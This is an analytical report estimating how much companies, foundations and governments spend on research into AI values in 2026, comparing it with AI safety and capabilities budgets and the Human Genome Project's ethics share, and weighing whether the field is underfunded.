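| Size of the known company teams | Documented |
| Time those teams spend on values research | Guessed |
| Staff at other companies and on OpenAI's collective alignment work | Guessed |
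| Salaries | Documented for Anthropic and OpenAI, inferred for the rest |
| Overhead multiplier of 1.6 | Inferred from a nonprofit's tax return |
| Extra company staff under the broad definition | Mostly guessed |
| Size of the itemised foundation grants | Documented |
| Values shares of those grants | Inferred from descriptions, partly guessed |
| Contributions of Coefficient Giving and Longview | Guessed |
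| Budgets of the named government programmes | Mostly documented |
| Values shares of those programmes | Guessed |
| Cost of an individual government grant | Inferred from Australian fellowships |
| Number of such grants | Guessed |
| Weight of 0.3 for work with several questions | Inferred from climate aid |

Only $0.6 million of the $17.9 million, about 3%, comes from grants and programmes of published size, and that figure depends on judgements about how much of each counts as values research. The rest contains at least one guess that could change it substantially.

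The total includes $0.9 million for Coefficient Giving, as a rough middle value between $0.3 million and $3.0 million. The foundation estimate reached the same $0.9 million by taking 0.9% of an assumed $100 million a year in AI spending. That spending figure was too low, since Manifund finds $324.3 million of grants for 2025 in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund alone. But the 0.9% values share was probably too high. It came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round, and the share in that fund's main track was only about 0.09%. Applied to $324.3 million, the higher share gives $3.0 million and the lower one gives $0.3 million.

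Newer figures would change the totals less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended $63.13 million, nearly twice the 2025 amount. If the same share counted toward the narrow total, that total would rise by about $0.3 million. The share may have risen too, since the fairness track grew from $1.8 million to $8.02 million. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. If all of that were grants, and a tenth of it still touched on AI's values, the broad total would rise by $2.1 million.

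### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table shows how the narrow total of $17.9 million changes when one assumption varies and the others stay at their middle values. It ranks the assumptions by the difference between the lowest and highest results.

| Rank | Assumption | What changes | Narrow total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company staff time | 8 or 50 full-time equivalents instead of 21 | 9.6 to 36.5 |
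| 2 | Company computing | Multiplier of 3.3 instead of 1.6 | 17.9 to 32.2 |
| 3 | Coefficient Giving | 0.09% of $324.3 million, or 0.9% of $1 billion | 17.3 to 26.2 |
| 4 | Company shares | Staff receive shares worth as much as their salaries | 17.9 to 26.3 |
| 5 | Number of government grants | 3 or 50 instead of 15 | 16.0 to 23.7 |
| 6 | Company salaries | $300,000 or $500,000 instead of $400,000 | 14.6 to 21.3 |
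| 7 | Digital minds | None or all of Longview's programme | 17.4 to 22.4 |
| 8 | Values shares of mixed foundation grants | Halved or doubled | 16.9 to 20.0 |
| 9 | OpenAI Foundation | Included at 0.9% of $250 million | 17.9 to 20.2 |
| 10 | Length of government grants | Five or three years instead of four | 17.4 to 18.8 |

Company staff time affects the total more than anything else, and the table may understate how much. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual guide to the field, roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on "iterative alignment", which mostly means adjusting models by training them on judgements of their output. The company estimate excludes nearly all of these people because their main job is to make training work. But someone on such a team sometimes has to decide which of two answers is better. If 500 people each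 spent one working day in 20 on such decisions, they would add 25 full-time equivalents and $16 million, more than the whole middle estimate for companies. Whether those days are research or ordinary product work is debatable.

Including more computing would raise the narrow total to $32.2 million in the middle case and $97.6 million in the high case. This change ranks second because it applies to the largest part of the total. A company could resolve much of the uncertainty by disclosing how many experiments its values researchers run and what those experiments cost, without revealing anything about its main training bill.

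The third row uses the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to allocate to catastrophic risks in 2026, according to Manifund. Some of that will presumably go to risks other than AI, and a values share of 0.9% is generous, so the result of $26.2 million is close to an upper limit. The OpenAI Foundation row uses Manifund's estimate of the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026. Applying the same share adds $2.3 million, but nobody outside the foundation knows whether that share is roughly right.

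Counting digital-minds work in full would moderately increase the narrow total, which includes only a tenth of the $5 million assumed for Longview's programme. Including the rest would add $4.5 million. Anyone who does so should also count company staff who study AI welfare. Anthropic has a Model Welfare team, according to Arb Research. Each full-time member would add about $640,000.

The length of grants hardly affects the narrow total, because most of the foundation money in it comes from annual budgets. It affects the broad total more, because that total includes several large grants whose terms are unknown. Shortening every assumed term by a year would raise the broad total by $2.6 million, and lengthening them all by a year would lower it by $1.4 million.

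The weight for work in which AI's values are one question among several doesn't affect the narrow total at all, but it has a large effect on the broad one:

broad total = $17.9 million + weight × $42 million

The $42 million is the full cost of the mixed work identified in the middle case. About $19 million of it is company staff time, and foundations and governments each pay for about $11 million. The broad total is $26.3 million if mixed work is given a weight of 0.2, $38.9 million at 0.5, and $60 million if it is counted in full, so anyone quoting the broad total should also quote the weight.

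### A check from research papers

Another way to estimate the size of the field is to start with the share of AI safety papers that concern values, then work out how many people that implies and what they cost. This avoids the guesses about company staff time and the number of government grants.

The largest published count is too broad to show directly what share of papers are about values. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, or 6.3% of the total: 2,874 with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms, and 609 with both. Values research isn't counted separately and could appear in any of these groups, so 6.3% is an upper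 limit on its share at these conferences, unless the search missed many relevant papers. The count doesn't cover philosophy journals.

Arb Research sorts papers and blog posts from 2025 into much finer categories. Leaving out its separate lists for each company, which would count some papers twice, the *Shallow review* contains 772 outputs. Three categories come close to the narrow definition:

- Model specs and constitutions: 11 outputs.
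- "Aligned to who?", on the variety of human values and cultures: 9.
- Aligning AI to the social contract, on rules that people might agree to after ideal civic deliberation: 8.

Together they make up 3.6% of the outputs. Another 48 are in four categories, such as shaping a model's character and measuring the values it already has, that probably treat AI's values as one question among several. Counting each of these 48 as 0.3 of an output raises the share to 5.5%.

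Both shares are approximate. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and work on model specs includes methods for making a model follow an existing document. One reader also reported that three outputs in an unrelated category had invented titles. Removing those three would leave the share at 3.6%, but the complaint is a reason not to treat the list as a careful bibliography.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents do technical AI safety work, while *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* puts the total number of AI safety researchers worldwide at 1,250. If 3.6% of them did values research, that would be about 22 full-time equivalents by the first estimate or 45 researchers by the second. The *Aligned to who?* page of the review's website estimates that 5 to 15 full-time equivalents work on the agenda that produced 9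 of the outputs. At the same rate, all 28 outputs in the three narrow categories would take 16 to 47 full-time equivalents.

The cost of a researcher depends on where they work. *A layman friendly summary* estimates that a research programme centred on a Berkeley laboratory has 8 to 12 researchers and about $1 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per researcher. A company researcher costs $640,000 in the middle case. Sixteen researchers at the first rate would cost $1.6 million, and 47 at the second would cost $30 million.

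The middle estimate of $17.9 million falls within that range. This only weakly confirms the estimate, because the highest figure is nearly 20 times the lowest and all three headcounts depend on Arb Research's list. But the check could have found a large error. If a third of safety papers had been about values, the middle estimate would have looked far too low.

### Why shares of papers and money differ

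Values research received 0.9% of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, a quarter of its 3.6% share of papers and posts. One likely reason is that philosophical work is cheaper than experiments. If a paper on values cost a tenth as much as other safety papers, 3.6% of the papers would take 0.4% of the money. If it cost a quarter as much, they would take 0.9%, as in the fund's round.

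A paper count is likely to miss much of what companies spend, because some of the work is never published. Several people may spend years on a company's constitution, which will appear in a list of outputs as one document, if at all. Arb Research's list of safety teams at Google DeepMind doesn't include an ethics or philosophy team, although the company estimate includes five full-time equivalents for values research there.

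Papers also lag behind their funding. Research published in 2025 may have begun two or three years earlier, so in a growing field, a year's papers tend to reflect a smaller budget than that year's spending. Some papers have no grant funding.

Estimates also differ because the label "value alignment" covers different kinds of work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a close reading of 94 influential papers for their views about value, started from four highly cited papers on training AI with human feedback or examples. The narrow definition excludes most work on training methods, so counting every paper on "value alignment" would make the share much larger.

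Counting organisations by subject would make the total much smaller. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts each technical organisation in one category, and the only organisation under "value learning" is the Meaning Alignment Institute, with three people. That is 0.5% of the 620 active staff on the list. The 40 people it lists at Anthropic are all under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so nobody who works on Claude's character is counted as a values researcher.

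### Which digits deserve trust?

The $17.9 million figure is too uncertain for the 9 to be meaningful, and even the 7 is barely meaningful. Both digits are useful only for checking the arithmetic. The result can fairly be quoted as "between $5 million and $55 million, perhaps near $20 million".

The total's order of magnitude is more reliable. If the 12 known philosophers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind spent only a quarter of their time on values research, at the lowest cost per employee, they would cost $1.4 million a year. The itemised foundation grants would bring the total to $2 million. The high estimate is just under $100 million, even with the larger allowance for computing. A much higher total would have to include spending that the narrow definition leaves out, such as pay for raters or for large parts of the teams that train commercial models.

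Even published figures can change quickly. Manifund expected Longview to give $350 million in 2026 in an earlier edition of its bulletin, but lowered the figure to $200 million in the current one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut the total for its 2026 round from $64.58 million to $63.13 million within about two weeks of announcing it. These changes hardly affect the total for values research, but they show that the later digits of a funder's total are unreliable before the year is over.

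Companies probably spend more than foundations and governments combined. The middle estimate for companies is three times the $4.5 million for the other two groups together, but the low estimate for companies, $3.8 million, is below that combined figure. Foundations and governments are too close to rank, since their middle estimates differ by only $0.5 million and their ranges almost entirely overlap.

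## How does it compare with spending on technical safety and on capabilities?

For every dollar that goes to values research in 2026, funders and companies probably spend a little over $100 on AI safety. Capabilities spending per dollar of values research is about $1,000 if it means the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use for research, and about $40,000 if it means everything that four of the largest technology firms plan to spend on data centres and other long-lived assets. These figures use the middle estimate of $17.9 million for values research under the narrow definition. The low estimate would make them nearly four times as large, and the high estimate would cut them to a third.

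### What the safety funders give

The most current count of AI safety philanthropy is the funder bulletin Manifund updated on 1 November 2026. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars, with notes on what the 2026 figures cover.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | All catastrophic risks, including some unrelated to AI |
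| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate for AI resilience |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | All its subjects, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 | Money it plans to "mobilize", much of it for policy work in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its main round only |
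| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | The first round of a new scheme in which several donors share evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | An estimate from private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | An estimate for academic research on AI safety |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Career changes and small projects, some in biosecurity |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | 10 | One year of Jan Beckers' pledge |
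| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projects that donors choose on its website |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Includes the last grants of the fund it replaced |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Giving appears to more than triple in a year partly because Manifund's table counts Coefficient Giving differently in each year. The 2025 figure adds up two public lists of grants, while the 2026 figure is the funder's entire plan for catastrophic risks. By mid-October, the same two lists showed $287 million for 2026. Three large grants missing from them add about $240 million: one to Resolution, one to Redwood Research that covers two years, and one for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. That leaves almost half of the planned $1 billion without a named recipient.

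The 2025 total is also too low because it excludes Astralis. According to a job advertisement, the foundation raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that may have been spent in 2025.

Double counting matters much less. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund's website in the first ten months of 2026, which was 39% of all the money Manifund moved. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and about $5 million of Lightcone's. Even if Coefficient's $1 billion included both of these contributions and all of BlueDot's grants, the known overlaps would come to only about $50 million, or 3% of the total.

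### How much of this is technical research?

Nobody has published the technical share of the $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (training people and building organisations), but it doesn't give a figure for each.

Other funders' priorities are even more mixed. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience covers defences against biological threats and cyber-attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the work on model safety is clearly technical safety research. Schmidt Sciences is much closer to a pure research funder, since its roughly $10 million for 2025 went to 27 research projects.

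A grant to a technical organisation can also pay for things other than technical research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to double the organisation's technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30. The same money is meant to fund a new governance team, at least 20 fellows a year and a third annual workshop. A donor could reasonably call all of this AI safety, but only some of it is research on how to make systems reliable.

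These differences make it risky to compare the bulletin with older counts. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) repeats an earlier statement that the funder spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Compared with that figure, $409 million in 2025 looks like a ninefold increase, or sevenfold without the $85 million from Coefficient's more general fund for catastrophic risks. The rest of the increase may be mostly real, but some of it could come from commitments that cover several years or from a broader definition of safety. The same caution applies to McAleese's totals.

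### How many people work on AI safety?

Headcounts avoid some of these problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with around 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and related subjects. The same author's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years and non-technical staff grew fivefold.

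The count is too high in some places and too low in others. Its technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, so removing the duplicate would cut the technical total by 10 or 40. One reader, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre did relevant work. Another reader, who does technical safety research at a university, thought the total was much too low because many people study safety at institutions that don't use the label. The author replied that an AI research tool had helped find organisations, and that the staff estimates came from their websites.

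### Safety spending inside companies

AI companies don't publish safety budgets, but the same headcount allows a rough estimate. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. At $640,000 per person, the middle figure used in the estimate for values research, these 90 people would cost about $58 million a year.

This figure is probably too low, because it may leave out most of the more than 500 full-time equivalents that Arb Research counts in iterative alignment. If 500 of them work at companies and none are among the 90, the total rises to $378 million. But training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one could fairly count much of that $378 million as product development. Both figures would roughly double with a larger allowance for computing.

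Company grants to outside researchers are small by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million, started in late 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. According to Manifund, the fund had named no new grantees in 2026 and appeared to be winding down. In September 2026 the company Mercor promised $5 million for safety research. Its listed interests include misalignment, interpretability and systems that escape from a test environment, but not which values AI should hold.

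### Values research beside safety research

The next table compares values research with safety spending of the same kind.

| Where the money comes from | Values research | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders in the bulletin, 2026 | $1.8 million | $1.85 billion | 1 to 1,050 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $0.9 million | $351 million | 1 to 390 |
| Company staff | $13.4 million | $58–378 million | 1 to 4, up to 1 to 28 |
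| All of the above, with other foundations and governments in the values total | $17.9 million | $1.9–2.2 billion | 1 to 107, up to 1 to 125 |

The $1.8 million is the part of the foundation estimate that comes from Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund. Half of it is a rough middle estimate for Coefficient, within a range of $0.3 million to $3.0 million. Coefficient's own ratio would be 1 to 1,170 at $0.3 million and 1 to 117 at $3.0 million.

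The gap is far narrower at companies than at foundations. This could be partly because a company has to decide how its chatbot should behave before selling it, while a foundation that wants to prevent a catastrophe can leave that decision to others. But some of the difference probably comes from how staff were counted. The estimate for values staff includes people who spend only part of their week on the subject, while all 40 Anthropic staff in the safety headcount are listed under interpretability. A survey of how both groups spend their time would probably find more safety staff and so a wider gap.

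The last row leaves out government spending on safety, so the true gap across all sectors is larger. For example, AI Forge, a programme run by the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, gives universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million to study how to interpret, control and test AI systems. A single award is 60% of the middle estimate for all government grants on values research in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia.

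### Research budgets at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best evidence about the cost of making AI more capable is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. The filing is a preliminary prospectus, so the company may still change it.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free use of Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Doubling that gives about $11.9 billion for the whole year.

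Doubling the figure for the first half of 2026 probably underestimates spending for the full year. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, an Asianet Newsable article that relies on a Wall Street Journal report, puts the total for all of 2025 at $7.3 billion. If spending grew as fast in the second half of 2026, research and internal use would cost almost $19 billion for the year.

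Anthropic's spending on people is harder to separate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion:

- $4.1 billion for training models
- $2.7 billion for serving customers
- $2.9 billion for staff and everything else

Epoch made this estimate before the prospectus appeared and calls it somewhat speculative. Its two computing figures total $6.8 billion, fairly close to the $7.3 billion reported later.

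OpenAI is larger but has disclosed less. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion. Those figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The costs include serving customers, so not all of the $34 billion went to research.

Computing for research and development took 42% of expenses at Anthropic, 45% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 59% at its competitor Z.ai, according to Epoch. If OpenAI's share was in that range, it spent between $14 billion and $20 billion on this computing. Adding Anthropic's $4.1 billion brings the total for the two companies to between $18.5 billion and $24 billion for 2025. OpenAI's real share could easily be outside the range.

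### Capital spending

The largest figure for comparison is the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. After their first-quarter results, the four planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

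This money pays for much more than AI research. The same data centre may train new models and answer customers' questions, and some data centres will store photographs or run websites. Amazon's spending also covers warehouses. Companies use these assets for years, so counting their full cost in 2026 overstates what that year's use costs. If the assets lasted five years on average, one year's share of the 2026 purchases would be $145 billion.

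Adding capital spending to AI companies' research budgets would also count some costs twice. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing between 2026 and 2036. If Amazon built a data centre in 2026 and rented it to Anthropic in 2028, the cost would appear first in Amazon's capital spending and again, as rent, in Anthropic's research budget.

### Which ratio is like for like?

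The next table sets each sum first against all values research and then, where possible, against the part that belongs to the same companies.

| Capabilities spending | Sum | Ratio to all values research ($17.9 million) | Ratio to values research at the same companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff and other costs, 2025 | $2.9 billion | 1 to 160 | 1 to 570 |
| Anthropic's computing for research and internal use, 2026 | $11.9 billion | 1 to 660 | 1 to 1,100 |
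| Research computing at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | $18.5–24 billion | 1 to 1,000, up to 1 to 1,300 | 1 to 2,100, up to 1 to 2,700 |
| One year's share of four firms' 2026 capital spending | $145 billion | 1 to 8,100 | Unknown |
| All of the four firms' 2026 capital spending | $725 billion | 1 to 40,500 | Unknown |

The most useful comparison is Anthropic's 1 to 1,100, because both figures cover the same company and year and include computing. In the middle estimate, Anthropic has eight full-time equivalents in values research. At salaries of $400,000, they cost $10.6 million with the larger allowance for experiments and $5.1 million without it. The lower figure is less than the company spends in four hours on computing for research and internal use.

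This comparison is flawed too, because Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. The $11.9 billion therefore includes computing for safety research, for experiments on Claude's character and for employees who use Claude to write emails. It also leaves out the salaries of capabilities researchers. These errors partly cancel, but there is no way to tell which is larger.

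The available figures don't allow a comparison of spending on researchers alone, which seems fairer still. The $2.9 billion in the top row includes lawyers, salespeople and rent. It also includes shares given to staff, which the estimate for values research leaves out. If Anthropic gave its values researchers shares worth as much as their salaries, the ratio in that row would be about 1 to 350 instead of 1 to 570.

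The ratio of Manifund's 2026 total for AI safety to the four firms' capital spending is about 1 to 390. People sometimes describe the imbalance in AI spending with a much larger figure, such as 1 to 10,000. For AI safety as a whole, that would require $18.5 trillion of capabilities spending in 2026, more than half the annual output of the American economy. For values research alone, it would be correct if capabilities spending were $179 billion. No sum in the table is that size, though one year's share of capital spending comes fairly close.

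The ratio of values research to other spending can also change while spending on values research stays the same. Anthropic's computing for research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Unless its spending on values research grew as fast, the ratio fell, even if the company hired several more philosophers.

### The Human Genome Project's 3–5%

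The Human Genome Project is a benchmark from another field. Scientists in several countries sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The project's American funders reserved part of their budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, announced the idea in 1988, when he took charge of the genome programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He seems to have chosen the size of the budget as a sign of good faith, without first estimating how much research the subject needed. NIH first set aside about 3% of its genome budget and later raised the share to 5%. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, set aside about 3%. In 1993 Congress required NIH's genome centre to set aside at least 5%.

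The Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. At 3% to 5% of that, research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) would have received between $81 million and $135 million over the life of the project.

The money paid lawyers, doctors, philosophers and social scientists to study practical problems that better genetic tests would create. Some tested ways to offer people screening for the cystic fibrosis gene and help them understand the result. Others studied what women should learn before a test for inherited breast cancer risk, or whether an insurer could turn someone down because of their genes. This work helped inform the debate that led to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how American employers and health insurers can use genetic information. Patients' groups and politicians also campaigned for the law for years,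 so the research deserves only part of the credit.

Some scientists thought the programme's money should have gone to sequencing. A committee of the House of Representatives complained in 1992 that the programme had no adequate way to turn its findings into policy. Others doubted that researchers who depended on the genome project for grants would ever conclude that part of it should stop. This last objection has some merit, and it applies more strongly to a philosopher employed by an AI company. But ELSI researchers had some protection because the law fixed their share of the project's budget, so the scientists who ran the project couldn't cut that share whenever sequencing became more expensive.

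The table shows what the same percentages would mean for AI.

| Annual budget | Sum | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, computer science | About $1 billion | $30 million | $50 million |
| Safety funders in Manifund's bulletin, 2026 | $1.85 billion | $56 million | $93 million |
| Anthropic's computing for research and internal use, 2026 | $11.9 billion | $356 million | $593 million |
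| Research computing at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | $18.5–24 billion | $555–720 million | $925 million–1.2 billion |
| Four firms' capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | $22 billion | $36 billion |

The top row is the closest match to the genome project, because both budgets are public money for science. It uses McAleese's figure for the foundation's spending on computer science, much of which is unrelated to AI. Three percent of that figure would be 12 times the middle estimate for government grants on values research in all five places.

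The bottom row is the least comparable. The genome project's budget paid for research and the equipment it required, while most of the $725 billion will pay for assets that also serve customers.

ELSI also covered far more than values research does. A modern equivalent would include work on AI's effects on jobs, privacy, schools and the law, most of which the narrow definition leaves out. A fairer comparison would use the broad definition and count mixed work in full, which gives $60 million. Adding all of Humanity AI's $100 million a year brings the total to about $160 million. That is still less than 1% of what Anthropic and OpenAI probably spent on research computing in 2025, though the total leaves out university salaries and many smaller grants.

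A percentage that made sense for the genome project could also have odd results at an AI company, where most of the research budget is spent on chips. If Anthropic spent 3% to 5% of $11.9 billion on values researchers at $640,000 each, it could employ between 560 and 930 of them, compared with about 600 people in the entire technical safety field in 2025.

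## Does a small total mean that the work is underfunded?

A small total doesn't by itself mean that the work is underfunded. A field is underfunded if an extra dollar would do more good there than in its next-best use, and a total of about $18 million a year doesn't show whether it would. There are still good reasons to think that values research needs more money. They depend mostly on who pays for the work and who benefits from it, and they support an increase of several million dollars a year much more clearly than one of several hundred million.

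### The public-goods argument

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and its producer can't easily stop anyone from using it. A published answer to a question about AI's values fits this description well. Suppose a $1 million study would work out what a chatbot should say when a patient's relatives disagree, and the answer would be worth $300,000 to each of ten AI companies. The study would be worth $3 million to the ten together, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $700,000 while its nine rivals got the answer for nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

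*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the costs come at the start and many of the benefits go to others, and that public grants therefore remain essential. The argument may apply even more strongly to values research, because a rival can copy a principle by reading it, while reproducing a safety technique may take engineers and computing. Companies still keep some of the benefit, since they can hold back their test results and customers may prefer a chatbot with a good character.

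Even a company with no rivals would have too little reason to pay for this research, because some of the people its chatbot affects are not its customers. Korinek and Balwit think that making AI systems take account of everyone they affect will generally require outside intervention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private investment in safety is least likely when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Poorly chosen values can easily cause such harms. If a chatbot agrees with its users slightly too often, millions of people may become a little worse at taking criticism from a spouse or colleague, and none of them could prove that the chatbot was the cause.

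Some donors share this view of companies' incentives. Cari Tuna, who founded Good Ventures with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, has said that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to deploy it safely, according to Observer. The stakes could also be large. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, by William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, says that one of the most valuable things people can do today is to work out what characters AI systems should have and get companies to build them that way. MacAskill and Davidson work on the subject themselves, so they are likely to think it important.

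The field also depends on very few funders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for 19 of the 21 full-time equivalents in the middle estimate for companies. Those 19 cost about $12 million a year, two-thirds of all spending on values research. Coefficient Giving's assumed $0.9 million is nearly half of the foundation money. If one of these four changed its priorities, much of the field could lose its income within a year, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees did in 2022.

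The public-goods argument shows that companies acting alone will probably spend too little, but not by how much. Foundations and governments exist partly to fill such gaps, and they could in principle have filled this one already.

### Average and marginal value

The average value of a field's funding is its total benefit divided by its total cost. The marginal value is the benefit the next dollar would add. A donor needs to know the marginal value, and it can be low even in a small field with an excellent record.

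The figures below are invented, and the points stand for whatever benefit the donor cares about.

| | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Benefit so far | 200 points | 6,000 points |
| Average benefit per $1 million | 10 points | 3 points |
| Benefit of the next $1 million | 1 point | 2 points |

In the small field, all the capable teams already have as much money as they can use, so the next million would go to a weaker team that mostly repeats their work. The large field has less impressive results on average, but it has a backlog of decent unfunded projects. The next dollar does twice as much good in the large field, but a donor who went by the averages would choose the small one.

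The answer can change if the donor is willing to wait. Suppose the next $1 million in the small field pays for training that adds only one point directly but produces two new teams, each of which can turn $1 million into six points the following year. The donor would then get 13 points for $3 million, compared with six points in the large field. So a field that can't use much money this year may still be a good place to give if the money creates teams that can use more later.

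### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors influenced by effective altruism often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. One version of the test defines the three so that multiplying them gives the good done by an extra dollar:

- **Importance:** the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
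- **Neglectedness:** the percentage by which an extra dollar increases resources.

A funding total shows only how neglected a field is. An extra $1 million would increase spending on values research by 5.6% at the middle estimate, 20% at the low one and 1.8% at the high one. The same amount would increase AI safety spending, which is about $1.9 billion, by 0.05%. Values research is therefore roughly 100 times more neglected at the middle estimate. That would make it the better use of the money unless its importance multiplied by its tractability were less than a hundredth of the figure for AI safety.

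A donor could reasonably believe that values research is underfunded. But someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, and that nobody will ever agree on what it should value, would score this research low on both importance and tractability. The hundredfold advantage is also uncertain, because it assumes that each extra dollar in a field does a little less than the one before. In a very small field, the first few million dollars may achieve almost nothing until there are enough researchers to check one another's work and a company willing to try out their ideas.

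Neglect can also be a sign that the work is a poor investment. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect is a weak guide to the impact of more funding if other funders have similar values, know the field and act fairly rationally, since they may have considered the work and rejected it. It is often better to ask why they passed it over. Companies have a reason to pass over even good work, because many of its benefits go to other people. Foundations' choices may depend partly on who advises them. Values research did far better in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness track than in its main one, though this may also be because applicants chose the track that suited them.

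*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* attacks tractability most directly. It argues that human values don't give AI developers a definite enough target, and that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. Even systems that behave well individually can do harm collectively. For example, if every chatbot helped its own user to appeal against a parking fine, the appeals office might stop working for everyone. The paper accepts that alignment research provides useful insight, but recommends investing now in reducing harm and making institutions more resilient.

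Korinek and Balwit accept much of the premise. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's preferences can guarantee a consistent ranking of all the options, unless one person dictates the result. With three options, for example, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. But they argue that an AI system can still respect the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. Larger groups will agree on less, so a chatbot with users in 100 countries will have fewer shared rankings to follow than one built for a single town. Researchers could find out where people agree and suggest fair ways to handle disagreements. This is a more modest and much more achievable aim than a complete theory of human values.

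### Philosophy is cheap

Values research needs a much smaller budget than capabilities research, because philosophical work doesn't require a data centre. The ratio of more than 1,000 to 1 at Anthropic mostly reflects the price of computing. It would grow if chips became more expensive, even though the questions about Claude's values would be no more urgent.

A more sensible target would be based on the questions that need answering. Suppose there are 30 hard questions, such as when a chatbot should contradict its user or how it should treat a contested election, and each needs three researchers. At a full cost of $200,000 per researcher, the work would cost $18 million a year, almost exactly the current total. At $640,000, the middle figure for company staff, it would cost about $58 million. The number of questions is invented, but the example shows that an adequate budget could be no more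 than a few times what funders already pay.

However, much of the current $18 million pays company staff to make decisions about their own products, so it doesn't fund 30 independent answers. Some studies also cost much more than paying a philosopher to write an argument, such as one that interviews the same people several times, in several languages, and then tests their choices on a real model. That is a reason to give some studies larger grants, but not to match the capabilities budget.

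### Do companies produce enough of it anyway?

A company can't sell an assistant without deciding how the assistant should behave, so companies do some values research, such as the work on Claude's constitution, as part of developing their products. If they would do all the useful work anyway, a donor's grant would add little.

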